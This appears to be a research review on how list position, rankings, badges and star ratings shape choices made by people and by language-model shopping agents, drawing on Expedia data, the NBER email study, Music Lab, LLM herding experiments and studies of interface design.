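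A small price difference was often enough to overcome this preference. First place was worth at most 3.2% of the price for the price-sensitive models, compared with 14% for GPT-4o mini and over 80% for two models that barely responded to price. For these price-sensitive models, position was close to a tie-breaker, which costs the buyer little but could matter a great deal to a seller whose product is always listed second. Guan and Cutrell saw a similar pattern in people.

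AI models differ in which positions on a page they favour. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed three models a mock shopping page with eight products in two rows of four. All three favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the product in the bottom right corner an estimated 4.5% of the time and a product in the middle of the top row about 25% of the time. An earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had favoured the bottom row, so a model update can change which sellers benefit.

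*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports a small test with three products in which being listed first lowered a product's chances of being chosen by 16 to 37 points across six models. The drop was statistically significant in five of them. Sellers and websites therefore can't assume that first place helps with every model.

Labels also affected which products the models chose in Allouah and colleagues' experiment. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to about 8% or 9%. A similar label had no significant effect on the e-book readers, but unlike the models, they saw it while a chatbot was arguing for the product.

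Telling a model to ignore position made little difference, and the effects persisted when the models received a plain text list instead of a picture of the page. Changing the task can help more. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, asked LLaMA 3.3 70B to rank films for a user, then reversed the list and asked again. The two rankings disagreed about the order of roughly one pair of films in six when the list had ten films, and about one in four when it had thirty. Some of this disagreement may be random, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

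When the model instead picked one film at a time until none were left, disagreement on the thirty-film lists fell to about one pair in six. Its top five also included more of the films that users had rated highly. With books, the same method made the rankings more consistent but less accurate.

Models made all of these choices, and a traveller can still turn down the suggestion. The e-book experiment allows a rough estimate of the combined effect. People in that experiment chose the promoted book 61% of the time when the chatbot argued for it, which left about 10% for each of the other four books in a typical set. Suppose travellers respond to a recommended hotel in the same way, and that coming first in the model's input raises a hotel's chance of being recommended by 26 percentage points. Its chance of being booked would then rise by about 13 points (0.26 × (0.61 − 0.10)). With the average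 first-place advantage of 2.9 points, the rise would be about 1.5 points.

These figures may be too high for an assistant with no instructions to sell, which would probably persuade fewer people. They would understate the influence of an agent that books without asking, because the model's choice is then the purchase. None of these experiments tested whether an arbitrary order of options changes a model's recommendation and, through it, a person's decision. Iannelli and Ai propose testing the second step, from recommendation to decision, by randomising which of several suitable products an assistant names and measuring how many people then visit it.

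## Field data from search, shopping and rating sites

Participants in laboratory experiments rarely risk much of their own money. Booking sites and shops have records of millions of choices that cost people hundreds of dollars, but in most of these records the best options are also ranked highest. Expedia's hotel-ranking algorithm, for instance, predicts clicks and purchases from each hotel's past clicks and purchases, its price and quality, and the traveller's own history. If a hotel at the top of such a list gets the most bookings, its position may have caused them, or the algorithm may have correctly put the most popular hotel first.

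Researchers can separate the effect of a ranking from the quality of the options if a site shuffles its results for some visitors. For star ratings, they can use rounding, because a site that rounds to the nearest half star can show different stars for two options that are almost equally good.

### Hotels in random order on Expedia

In 2013, Expedia released data on searches from the previous eight months for a competition to improve its ranking algorithm. In about a third of these searches, it had listed the hotels in random order. Ursu used this random ordering to measure the effect of position in a doctoral dissertation, *The Power of Rankings* (2016). The data cover 166,036 searches, with an average of 27 hotels on the first page of results. Travellers could see each hotel's price, stars and review score on the list, and had to click on a hotel to see more or book it.

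The table covers only the random lists and compares each group of positions with position 21 and below. The figures account for the hotel's features, the destination and the type of trip.

| Place in the list | Difference in the chance of a click | Difference in the chance that a click led to a booking |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | +6.2 points | 0.0 points |
| 6–10 | +2.7 points | −0.1 points |
| 11–15 | +1.4 points | −0.1 points |
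| 16–20 | +0.8 points | −0.2 points |

Position had a large effect on clicks but no measurable effect on whether people booked a hotel once they had clicked on it. About 7% of clicks in the random lists led to a booking, and that rate is unlikely to have differed by more than about 0.6 percentage points between the top five places and the bottom of the list.

In Expedia's normal ranking, by contrast, hotels near the top got more clicks and also more bookings per click. The random lists suggest that the extra bookings per click came from the quality of the hotels Expedia had placed there. Without those lists, the pattern could be mistaken for travellers deferring to the order even after reading about a hotel.

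The result counts against trust bias at the booking stage, but it is limited evidence about how travellers choose between hotels. In 93% of all searches, the traveller clicked on only one hotel, so the test mostly shows whether people booked the hotel they had opened or booked nothing. If travellers compared two hotels on the list and opened only the higher one because they trusted the ranking, that bias would show up in the clicks instead.

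Selection could also hide a slight preference for hotels at the top of the list. If reaching a lower hotel takes effort, people should click on it only when it looks unusually promising, and should then book it more often. This could offset the preference and make the booking rates equal. A simpler explanation is that many travellers never scrolled down to the lower hotels, so a hotel's position determined how many people saw it but had little effect on what they thought of it.

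### Effort or expectation

The extra clicks near the top could still come from trust that travellers had built up in Expedia's usual ranking. Ursu tried to rule this out using advertisements for discounted, unnamed hotels. Expedia put each of these offers in fifth place and moved the hotel it had ranked fifth down to sixth. Because that hotel's rank among the ordinary listings was the same, Ursu argues that travellers' expectations of it should not have changed, and that any loss of clicks must come from the effort of looking further.

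The hotel's click rate fell by about 2 percentage points after adjustment for its features. The table implies a drop of only about 0.7 points per place in this part of the list, so the advertisement may have taken some clicks itself. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 4 points. The argument also depends on travellers judging a hotel by its rank among the hotels, when they may simply judge it by how far down the page it is. Effort is therefore a plausible cause, but the test does not rule out expectations.

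The 2018 journal version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average position effect at $1.92. (The dissertation's estimate was $2.64.) The figure comes from a model based on Weitzman's search rule, in which the cost of opening a hotel's page depends on its place in the list:

cost = exp(k + δ × place)

Here k sets the basic cost and δ determines how quickly it rises. On average, one place further down adds $1.92 to the cost of looking at a hotel, so nine places add about $17. One place is worth little compared with the average room price of about $160 a night, but the gap between first and tenth place could easily decide which of two similar hotels a traveller opens. Earlier researchers, who did not have randomly ordered lists, had put the effect of position as high as $35, but they were probably also measuring the quality of the hotels near the top.

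Ursu's $1.92 estimate doesn't show whether attention or trust is responsible, because the model attributes the whole position effect to the cost of looking. Using a different model, Greminger, who also used Expedia's random lists, estimates that scrolling down to one more hotel costs travellers only 2 cents. In Greminger's model, travellers discover hotels only by scrolling, and even a tiny cost stops them because they are unlikely to book the next hotel. Ursu's model assumes that they can see the whole list from the start, so only a much larger cost can explain why they pass over hotels that look good.

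Greminger's model also allows travellers to expect worse hotels further down the list, and the estimates suggest that they do. This would be trust in the order, even though the order was random. Greminger inferred these expectations from how quickly clicks and bookings fell from one position to the next, rather than by asking travellers, so the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how people search. The Expedia data are good evidence that position affects choices mainly through which hotels people open, but much weaker evidence of why people open the ones at the top.

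### What a better order would be worth

On average, moving a hotel up one place in the random lists raised its chance of a click by 0.14 percentage points and its chance of a booking by 0.008 points. Over the 13 places from the middle of a typical list to the top, these gains add up to about 40% of the average click rate and about 40% of the average booking rate. The two proportions are almost equal, as expected if position doesn't affect whether people book after they click.

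Some hotels gain more than others from a higher position. Greminger estimates that a cheap hotel (at the 10th percentile of prices) gains 0.19 points in clicks for each place it moves up, while an otherwise similar expensive one (at the 90th percentile) gains less than 0.07. In bookings, the cheap hotel gains about five times as much as the expensive one. Hotels with good reviews, more stars or a better location also gain more.

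This matters for sites that earn a commission on each booking. Putting expensive hotels first raises the average booking price but reduces the number of bookings. To see which effect is stronger, Greminger used the model to simulate two new rankings. One orders hotels by how much a traveller could expect to gain from discovering them. The other is designed to raise revenue and is built from the bottom up, by trying every hotel in last place, keeping the one that yields the highest predicted revenue, and repeating this for each higher place.

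| Change compared with random order | Expedia's own ranking | Ranking for travellers' benefit | Ranking for revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bookings | +1.8% | +12.1% | +9.8% |
| Average price of a booking | −0.4% | −5.5% | +0.7% |
| Site's revenue | +1.4% | +5.9% | +10.5% |
| Benefit to a traveller who books | +$2.15 | +$12.20 | +$9.30 |

By this estimate, Expedia's ranking in 2012 and 2013 was only slightly more useful to travellers than no ranking at all. A good ranking would have been worth $12.20 to each person who booked, nearly all of it from finding a better hotel and only 17 cents from less scrolling. Even the ranking designed for revenue would have left travellers better off than Expedia's did.

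These are predictions from a model, and other researchers have reached less reassuring conclusions from the same data. According to Greminger, the ranking in Ursu's article that would most help travellers reduces the site's revenue in three of the four destinations studied, and Compiani et al. (2023) find that a ranking designed for revenue would leave travellers substantially worse off. Greminger traces the disagreement to the assumption that people see the whole list at once. A model with that assumption underestimates how steeply bookings fall with position, and therefore how much revenue a site loses by ranking the hotels people want low in the list. Because revenue depends on bookings, this is a good reason to prefer Greminger's answer. But the older kind of model fits the fall in clicks better, so neither describes travellers' behaviour completely.

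All of these simulations hold prices fixed, though hotels may change their prices to keep a high place in the list. Eisfeld (2023) collected listings from Expedia and found that its algorithm tended to show a hotel lower down at times when the hotel charged more. A hotel that raises its price then loses customers both because the room costs more and because fewer people see it. Eisfeld's simulation suggests that this makes prices €1.89 lower on average than under a random order. If so, travellers who never look past the first few hotels still benefit, because their habit gives hotels a reason to compete for those places.

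### An e-mail list in arbitrary order

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American organisation that circulates new economics papers, used to send more than 23,000 subscribers a weekly e-mail listing about 20 papers in the order in which staff had finished processing them. Unlike users of a booking site, who have some reason to expect the best options first, subscribers had no reason to expect the best papers at the top. *It's Good to Be First* (Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues, 2017) compared papers that appeared in the same week.

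The first paper on the NBER list got about 33% more views, 30% more downloads and 27% more citations than its merits alone would predict. Papers averaged 13.6 citations, so 27% is between three and four extra citations for a typical paper. The position was not strictly random, since it depended partly on the day the authors submitted the paper and how long the checks took. But it showed no significant relation to signs of quality such as having a highly cited author, and no one had ever asked the NBER employee who made the list for a better place.

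Views and downloads fell gradually with position, but the first paper did much better than that trend would predict, and the last paper also did better than expected. Subscribers were therefore not simply reading down the list until they had found enough. Trust in the order wouldn't explain the last paper's advantage, because someone who believed that the best papers came first would have the least reason to open the last one. Feenberg and colleagues suggest that busy people skim the list and notice the papers in its most prominent places. The advantage of first place seemed to be larger in longer lists and smaller in summer, when subscribers may have had more time.

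An earlier study by Novarese and Wilson shows why the arbitrary order matters. It found a similar advantage for papers placed first at random in another series of announcements. But those announcements normally listed papers in descending order of estimated value, so readers may have had good reason to favour the top.

The effect on citations is more surprising than the effect on views, because many subscribers were experts and researchers have usually had months to find alternatives before they cite a paper. The likely explanation is that people can't cite a paper they have never come across, so a small difference in early attention lasts. Feenberg and colleagues did not test whether anyone cited a worse paper as a result. They also could not see the shorter lists sent to the roughly half of subscribers who had chosen particular topics. A paper in fifth place on the full list might have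 been first on one of these, which probably made the measured effect smaller than the true one.

In September 2015, the NBER began to randomise the order of papers in its e-mails for each subscriber. Quartz's *Data-shamed, economists are turning an influential email into an experiment about bias* quotes the announcement by NBER president Jim Poterba, which cited the study. Each paper now comes first in roughly the same number of e-mails, which spreads the advantage among papers but gives individual readers no reason to look further down the list.

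### Restaurants on either side of a half star

As with list positions, the effect of star ratings is hard to isolate, because restaurants with more stars usually serve better food. Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder addressed this problem in *Learning from the Crowd*, a 2012 study of restaurants in San Francisco. The review site Yelp calculated each restaurant's average rating but displayed it to the nearest half star, so an average of 3.74 appeared as 3.5 stars and an average of 3.76 as 4. Restaurants just above and just below the threshold serve almost equally good food, so if those above it do much better, the displayed stars must be responsible.

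Anderson and Magruder used online reservations to see how often restaurants sold out. An extra half star made a restaurant sell out 19 percentage points more often, a 49% increase, which implies a rise from about 39% of the time to about 58%. The effect was larger when diners had little other information about a restaurant. If owners near a threshold posted fake reviews to get over it, the restaurants on each side would differ in more than their stars. Anderson and Magruder checked for this and found no sign of it.

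This is strong evidence that scores affect how people spend their own money, but it doesn't show that diners relied on the stars too much. Someone who sees 4 stars can reasonably guess that the average is close to 4, and that a restaurant with 3.5 stars is about half a star worse. That guess is right for most pairs of restaurants and badly wrong only for those near a threshold, where Yelp's rounding turned a gap of 0.02 stars into one of 0.5. The error therefore comes partly from the display. Diners could have avoided it by reading the reviews, but the size of the jump suggests that many didn't, or that the reviews didn't change their minds.

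The threshold also can't separate the direct effect of the stars on diners from their indirect effects. If some diners sorted or filtered restaurants by stars, those that gained a half star would also have been shown to more people, and part of the 19 points would be an effect of position.

Official ratings seem to influence higher-stakes decisions too. The US government gives up to five stars for quality to Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that older Americans can choose in place of the standard public insurance. In a 2013 study in *JAMA*, Reid and colleagues found that one more star was associated with a 9.5-percentage-point increase in the likelihood of enrolling in a plan among people choosing one for the first time. Among people switching plans, the increase was 4.4 points.

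These figures are less convincing as evidence of the stars' own influence. Reid and colleagues adjusted for other features of the plans, but the plans they compared differed in quality, not just in how the government had rounded their scores. A plan with more stars may also have had better doctors or a better reputation, and people could have chosen it for those reasons without looking at the rating. The figure may be smaller for people who switched because experience with a plan made them rely less on stars, but they may also differ in other ways.

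### How early clicks raise a ranking

On most sites, rankings and scores change in response to what users do. Expedia's algorithm counts past clicks and purchases, so a hotel that gets clicks because it ranks high is more likely to keep its rank.

The two hotels from the attention model show how ranking by clicks can preserve whatever order a site starts with. The Birch is more appealing, but only 60% of travellers look at the second place. If the Alder starts on top, it gets 30 clicks from every 100 travellers and the Birch gets 24. A site that ranks hotels by their clicks will leave the Alder on top, and more data will only make the wrong order look more certain. If the Birch had started on top, it would have led by 40 clicks to 18 and stayed there.

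The Birch would still overtake the Alder from second place if it appealed to more than half of the people who looked at it, because 60% of 50% is 30%. The feedback loop can therefore keep a somewhat worse hotel on top indefinitely, but not a much worse one.

A site can correct the error if it knows what share of people look at each position. It would divide the Birch's 24 clicks by 0.6 to get 40, and move the Birch to the top. Random lists are valuable to sites partly because they provide this information. In a press release from INFORMS, the publisher of the 2018 article, Ursu says that measuring the effect of position lets sites promote relevant products over ones that people chose "merely because of their past rank". Correcting clicks does not correct ratings, which may also have moved toward the scores people saw.

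### The Music Lab experiments

Feedback loops are hard to observe on a real site because each hotel or song has only one history, and nobody can rerun that market to see whether another song would have become the hit. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reran a market in an experiment called Music Lab, in which 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

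The experiment assigned each participant to one of nine separate "worlds" with the same songs. In eight, people could see how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. In the ninth, people saw no counts, and the downloads there served as a measure of each song's appeal. In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with the counts beside them. In the second, they appeared in a list with the most downloaded songs first.

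The counts made success more unequal and harder to predict, because different songs became hits in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the songs also appeared in order of popularity. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere. We would expect this from the example of the two hotels, since a lucky start can outweigh a moderate difference in quality but not a very large one.

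The comparison between the two versions is good evidence that order strengthens a feedback loop, but it doesn't isolate the effect of position. The list put popular songs first, but it also replaced a grid layout and made it much easier to see which songs were popular.

In a 2008 experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts let songs build up real download counts and then secretly inverted them, giving the most popular song the lowest count, the second most popular the second lowest, and so on. For most songs, the false counts were partly self-fulfilling. Songs given a high count attracted more downloads than they otherwise would have, and songs given a low one attracted fewer.

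The best songs still recovered in the long run. People also downloaded fewer songs overall in the inverted worlds, perhaps because those who started with the apparent favourites were disappointed and gave up. If so, many people used the ranking to choose what to hear, but it did not fully determine what they liked. The recovery also depended on people continuing to try songs near the bottom. That was more likely with 48 free songs than it would be with hundreds of hotels, where trying one means paying for a night's stay.

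### The same market with language models

Software agents now make some of the choices that feed these loops. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the Music Lab design with 168,480 agents run on 13 language models, each agent with an invented personality and taste in music. The researchers generated 48 new songs, so that the songs could not have been in any model's training data, and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent chose four titles, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

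For every model, one world showed no information about other agents' choices. Eight worlds showed how many recommendations each song had so far, with the titles in random order. Another eight also sorted the titles by that number and told the agents so. To measure herding, Hashemi and colleagues calculated how far the recommendations in each of these worlds departed from those that the same model made independently:

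D = Σ p(i) × log[p(i) / q(i)]

Here p(i) is song i's share of all recommendations when agents can see the counts, and q(i) is its share when they can't. D is zero if the two sets of shares are identical, and it grows quickly when p(i) is much larger than q(i) for a few songs.

The models' average D was about nine times that of the human participants in Music Lab when the titles were in random order, and about four times when they were sorted. The models differed widely. With sorted titles, GPT-5's D was close to the human figure, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, was more than eight times as high. Models that reason step by step before answering were less affected than the others.

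Sorting the titles raised average herding by 65% in twelve of the models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the exception. Limited attention doesn't explain this well, because when there were no counts, most of the models chose about equally often from all 48 positions. The order mattered when the agents knew it reflected popularity. This looks more like trust in a ranking than a failure to read down the list, although sorting may also have made the highest counts easier to pick out. People, by contrast, strongly favoured certain positions even without counts.

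The models were also worse than people at recovering from early choices that didn't match the songs' appeal. Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each world to see whether later choices agreed better with the songs' independent appeal. In the human data, agreement improved in 15 of 16 worlds. The correlation with appeal rose from 0.58 to 0.66 when the songs were sorted by popularity, and from 0.63 to 0.77 when they were in random order. Among the models with sorted titles, the average change was close to zero. In all 13 models, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later share better than its appeal did.

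The comparison with people is rough. The people heard the songs, could try as many as they liked and downloaded the ones they wanted, whereas each agent had to pick exactly four titles and had no use for the music. When the researchers let agents pick twelve titles, herding declined, but the main differences between models remained. Each world also contained copies of only one model. A real market would mix people with several kinds of agent, and their different preferences might break up a cascade that identical agents would sustain.

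More capable models generally herded less. The correlation between a model's score on a broad index of ability and its herding with sorted titles was −0.85. Stronger models have since come out, so the figures may already overstate the problem for the best agents. But herding less did not reliably lead to recovery from a bad start.

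## What users say about following rankings

Booking records show which hotel a traveller chose but not why, so it helps to ask users. Researchers have often asked people whether they like or trust recommendations, but seldom whether an option's rank affected their choice. The clearest direct reports come from students using search engines and people choosing what to watch on Netflix.

Hargittai, Fullerton and colleagues (2010) watched 102 first-year students at an American university look up a dozen things online, such as a map of Darwin's voyage. The researchers encouraged the students to talk as they worked and told them only that the study was about how people find information. Over a quarter said at some point that they had chosen a site because the search engine listed it first. When a researcher asked one student what site she was on, she replied, "Oh, I don't know. The first thing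 that came up."

This figure counts each student who said it at least once, so a student who said it in one of a dozen tasks counts the same as one who always took the first result. Others may have followed the ranking without mentioning it.

For *User's Dilemma* (2024), Romero Meza and D'Urso interviewed 12 Netflix users in Colombia, aged 30 to 36, for about 20 minutes each. One question was "How often do you choose something from the recommended lists?" Eleven of the 12 relied mainly on these lists, and several went straight to the "Top 10". Users can choose from a list without favouring its first item, and only Participant 8 clearly described using rank to decide. This viewer checked whether a title was "number one, two, three" before choosing, but also read descriptions and looked at how many episodes a series had.

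### The reasons people give

Users most often said they followed rankings to save time. Ten of the 12 Netflix users said the lists shortened their search, and nine said the lists made choosing easier. One looked mostly at the main page "so I don't have to think too much". This fits the search-cost explanation, but all 12 spent at least 10 minutes browsing when they wanted something new, and some spent 30. They were also comparing Netflix with an imagined version without lists.

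Recruiters similarly say they use rankings because a database can hold too many candidates to search by hand. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) draws on interviews with two recruiters and a software developer about a tool that ranks the candidates in a firm's database. A recruiter checks that the AI's list makes sense, then contacts top-ranked candidates along with others from elsewhere. The procedure is sensible, and nothing in the account suggests that the recruiters felt the ranking was drawing them toward the top candidates.

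Trust came up often too. Nine of the Netflix users thought the system's recommendations might satisfy them more than their own choices. But they disagreed about what the rankings meant. Participant 11 trusted the Top 10 because "they’re highly rated by all users", while Participant 5 thought Netflix based it on each person's profile. One of the students said, "I depend a lot on Google." Hargittai and colleagues interpret choosing the first result as a sign of trust, but a student who just wanted to finish quickly would do the same.

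When browsing tired them, the Netflix users mostly described giving up rather than taking whatever was first. Ten of them had left the site at least once without choosing anything. Participant 12 explained that looking through one list after another "ends up making me tired, and I’d rather turn it off". A traveller who needs a room tonight can't leave without choosing, so fatigue may have a different effect on a booking site.

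There is little testimony that people follow a ranking because they fear having to justify departing from it. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters for about an hour each. Many felt they had to use generative AI, citing instructions from management, pressure to be more productive and applicants' own use of AI. But recruiters can feel pressure to use a tool without being afraid to overrule it.

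Concern about appearances can also discourage people from following AI advice. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants answered two questions shortly before a video call. In the treatment group, 42 people felt uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 in the control group. In the same group, 38 strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI's recommendations, compared with 55 in the control group. The paper suggests that the treatment made people feel less free to follow the AI. Professionals may feel the same way if their colleagues expect independent judgement, but they may feel less free to override the AI if their employer audits every override.

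### People who resist the ranking

None of the Netflix users quoted in the study described skipping the top title as a rule. Participant 7 came closest, estimating that only 20–30% of what they watched came from the lists, which mostly showed things they had already seen or whatever was new or popular. Three of the 12 said they would prefer Netflix without recommendation lists. One of them liked the idea of thinking, "I was responsible for this."

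Some physicians objected to a ranking because of who had designed it. In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026), 22 physicians chose among five antidepressants for three fictional patients, using a different version of a decision aid for each. One version showed only the predicted chances of remission and side effects. Another ranked the drugs using weights that three senior psychiatrists had chosen, and the third ranked them using weights the physician set.

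Three physicians agreed to an interview afterwards. One said that weighing the outcomes was "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing". Another, a primary-care physician, preferred the experts' ranking because "it felt like magic", and saw little point in an AI that left the weights to the user. The two disagreed about whether a ranking should include someone else's judgement of what matters, a separate question from whether the predictions are accurate. Three volunteers are too few to show how common either view is.

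### Comparing reports with behaviour

Kleinerman and colleagues also asked every physician, "Did you change your initial treatment selection following the decision support?" The software separately recorded the drug that each physician chose before and after using the aid, though the first choice was missing in some cases. The published percentages imply these counts:

| What the aid showed | Said they changed their choice | Recorded as changing it |
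|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 12 of 22 | 5 of 19 |
| Ranking with experts' weights | 8 of 22 | 3 of 19 |
| Ranking with the physician's own weights | 13 of 22 | 6 of 18 |

The physicians reported changes in 33 of 66 cases (50%), while the software recorded 14 in the 56 cases with complete data (25%). Even if the physicians had switched drugs in all ten of the other cases, there would have been only 24 changes, so at least nine of the reported changes don't match the record. Some physicians may have said yes because the aid had affected their thinking or made them more confident, but their answers alone would have overstated how often they switched drugs. Neither figure shows whether the physicians who switched moved to the top-ranked drug.

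People can also fail to report what influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), Wang, Goyal and colleagues showed 278 people four products, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves. The summary came before the reviews in half the conditions and after them in the other half. Participants rated each product after every new piece of information, then ranked the sources by helpfulness.

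In about two-thirds of cases, people gave the higher rank to whichever source, the reviews or the summary, had moved their ratings more. In about 28%, they ranked the reviews higher although the summary had moved their ratings more, and in about 5% they made the opposite mistake. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much the summaries influence them.

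The 28% may overstate the problem. If a summary praising a camera raises someone's rating from 3 to 5, the top of the scale, equally favourable reviews can't raise it further. The whole increase is then attributed to the summary, even if the reviews alone would have had the same effect. The person might reasonably find the reviews more helpful because they confirmed the summary. Wang and colleagues also had not planned this analysis in advance, and their experiment tested the placement of summaries rather than ranked lists.

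The students' reports of their own habits look too favourable. In a survey, those who took part in the search sessions said they checked a site's author between "sometimes" and "often" when looking for information for school (an average of 3.3 on a five-point scale). During the sessions, about 10% mentioned an author or an author's credentials, and none of them checked. The sessions weren't schoolwork, so the students may be more careful when searching for graded work.

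The recruiters' claims are harder to check. They told Surati and colleagues that they had the final say, but the researchers argue that AI had already shaped the decisions by defining job requirements, creating interview rubrics and summarising candidates' interviews. This is plausible, but interviewing recruiters can't show whom they would have hired without the AI. Three recruiters withheld details because of company policy, and others may have described how they were supposed to work rather than how they did.

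What people say about their choices sometimes matches what they choose. In *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022), people chose hotels using either a standard display of user ratings or one with more detail about who had given each rating. Those with the detailed display said they considered the overall distribution of ratings more, and fewer of them chose hotels whose ratings showed a typical sign of biased reviewing. They may have found this easy to report because the display drew their attention to the distribution.

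Users can also understand their own habits and still miss a manipulation. A student could know that they usually click the first result, for example, but not realise that someone has put the wrong page there. Few readers in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues noticed that the shop was promoting certain books, and none of the students in the 2005 Google experiment suspected that anyone had changed the order of the results.

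### Why people misreport influences

The best-known evidence that people misjudge what influenced them comes from two studies of position effects described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). Passersby in shops picked the best-quality item from a row of four. In one study, 378 people compared different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people compared identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody in either study mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

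People can also report an influence that didn't occur. Nisbett and Wilson showed a film to students while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on the students' ratings, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating. They also describe an unpublished anchoring experiment in which 60 students estimated how people had behaved in three studies, some after learning how one person had behaved. Those who saw this anchor said they had relied on it moderately, whether it had affected their estimates a great deal or not at all.

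Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by judging which causes seem plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the actual cause. In several of the studies, people who had only read a description of the experiment predicted the same influences that participants reported. This would explain why the students readily said they had picked a site because it came first. Following Google's order seems a respectable way to choose a website, but choosing stockings by their place on a table seems silly. On this account, people should be more willing to cite a "#1" label than a place in an unnumbered list, even if both affect their choices equally.

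Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some people in the shop studies may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that position may have been only one of several causes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking results don't show that introspection about deciding is untrustworthy, because sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes. A shopper may, for example, correctly report having compared the fabric without knowing why the last pair seemed softer. The distinction is reasonable, but a researcher measuring a position effect needs to know the cause.

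More recent evidence suggests that people know a good deal about how they weigh the attributes they are shown. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people. In three of them, participants made 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights that best explained their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. Outsiders who had seen all of a person's choices estimated the weights less accurately, so people were probably not just inferring them from their choices.

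A traveller can therefore probably say how much price or distance from the station mattered. But Morris and colleagues listed the attributes in a table and told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. They didn't test whether people could report the effect of a subtle cue, and they suggest that less explicitly displayed influences may be harder to notice.

Users who give a good reason for a choice may also have thought of it after choosing. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes handed them the other face as if they had picked it. People who missed the switch explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. A traveller who books the Alder because it is listed first could likewise find a reason in its description afterwards.

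When people explain a choice, they tend to talk about the options rather than the system. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), participants who explained how they reached their decisions mostly named the features they had focused on. Those without AI support named 3.08 features on average, and those who saw only an AI's recommendation named 2.01. The recommendation may have led people to consider fewer features, or they may have mentioned the AI in place of some features.

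A researcher could test whether people can accurately report a position effect by combining the method of Morris and colleagues with shuffled lists. Each participant would choose a hotel from each of a hundred randomly ordered lists, then estimate how much position had influenced their choices. The researcher could then measure each participant's preference for the top place and compare it with that estimate.

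## Interface designs that weaken or strengthen the effect

People who don't notice that a ranking has influenced them can't easily correct for it, so designers have tried changing the interface. They can add a step before the system's choice appears, change the list itself, or change the text around it. Most of these changes take extra time or reduce the benefit of good advice. A design that helps when the system is wrong can therefore lower overall accuracy if the system is nearly always right.

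### Judging before the advice appears

A traveller who has already picked the Birch can compare the site's choice with their own. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) tested this idea with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. They read classroom scenarios and, for each one, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in front of the class but took notes and finished the work. The wrong recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and suggested calling on pupils at random. An answer counted as right only if both the plan and the reason matched those a panel of seven experts had approved.

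One group answered, saw an AI's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. Another group saw the recommendation first, answered, and could then reread the scenario and revise their answer. Both groups received six correct and six incorrect recommendations and didn't know which were which. A third group worked without AI.

| Final answers | Judged first | Saw the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
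| Right, when the recommendation was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the wrong recommendation in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right, when the recommendation was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the recommendation was wrong, people who saw it first did worse than people without AI, while those who judged first did about as well as people without AI. Both AI groups answered twice, so having a second chance doesn't alone explain the benefit of judging first. Those who judged first were still willing to change their minds, switching from a wrong answer to the right one in 19.5% of the cases with a right recommendation.

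The results for right recommendations were nearly equal, but they don't rule out a substantial loss from judging first. Converted to percentages, Yan's confidence interval runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 3. The experiment also used only 12 scenarios, always in the same order, and half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than most people would tolerate from a real system.

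In Agudo and colleagues' Spanish experiment on criminal cases, judging first produced a lead of only about 6 points, which could be due to chance. Each person judged one case, so the margin of error is wide enough to include Yan's 16 points, and the two results don't conflict.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI's help, is harder to reconcile with Yan's study. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful, though the extra step did not make them slower. Judging first seems to have made them less responsive to advice in general, rather than better at telling good advice from bad. Similarly, the family doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses only after giving their own did not improve significantly,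 while those who saw it at the start did.

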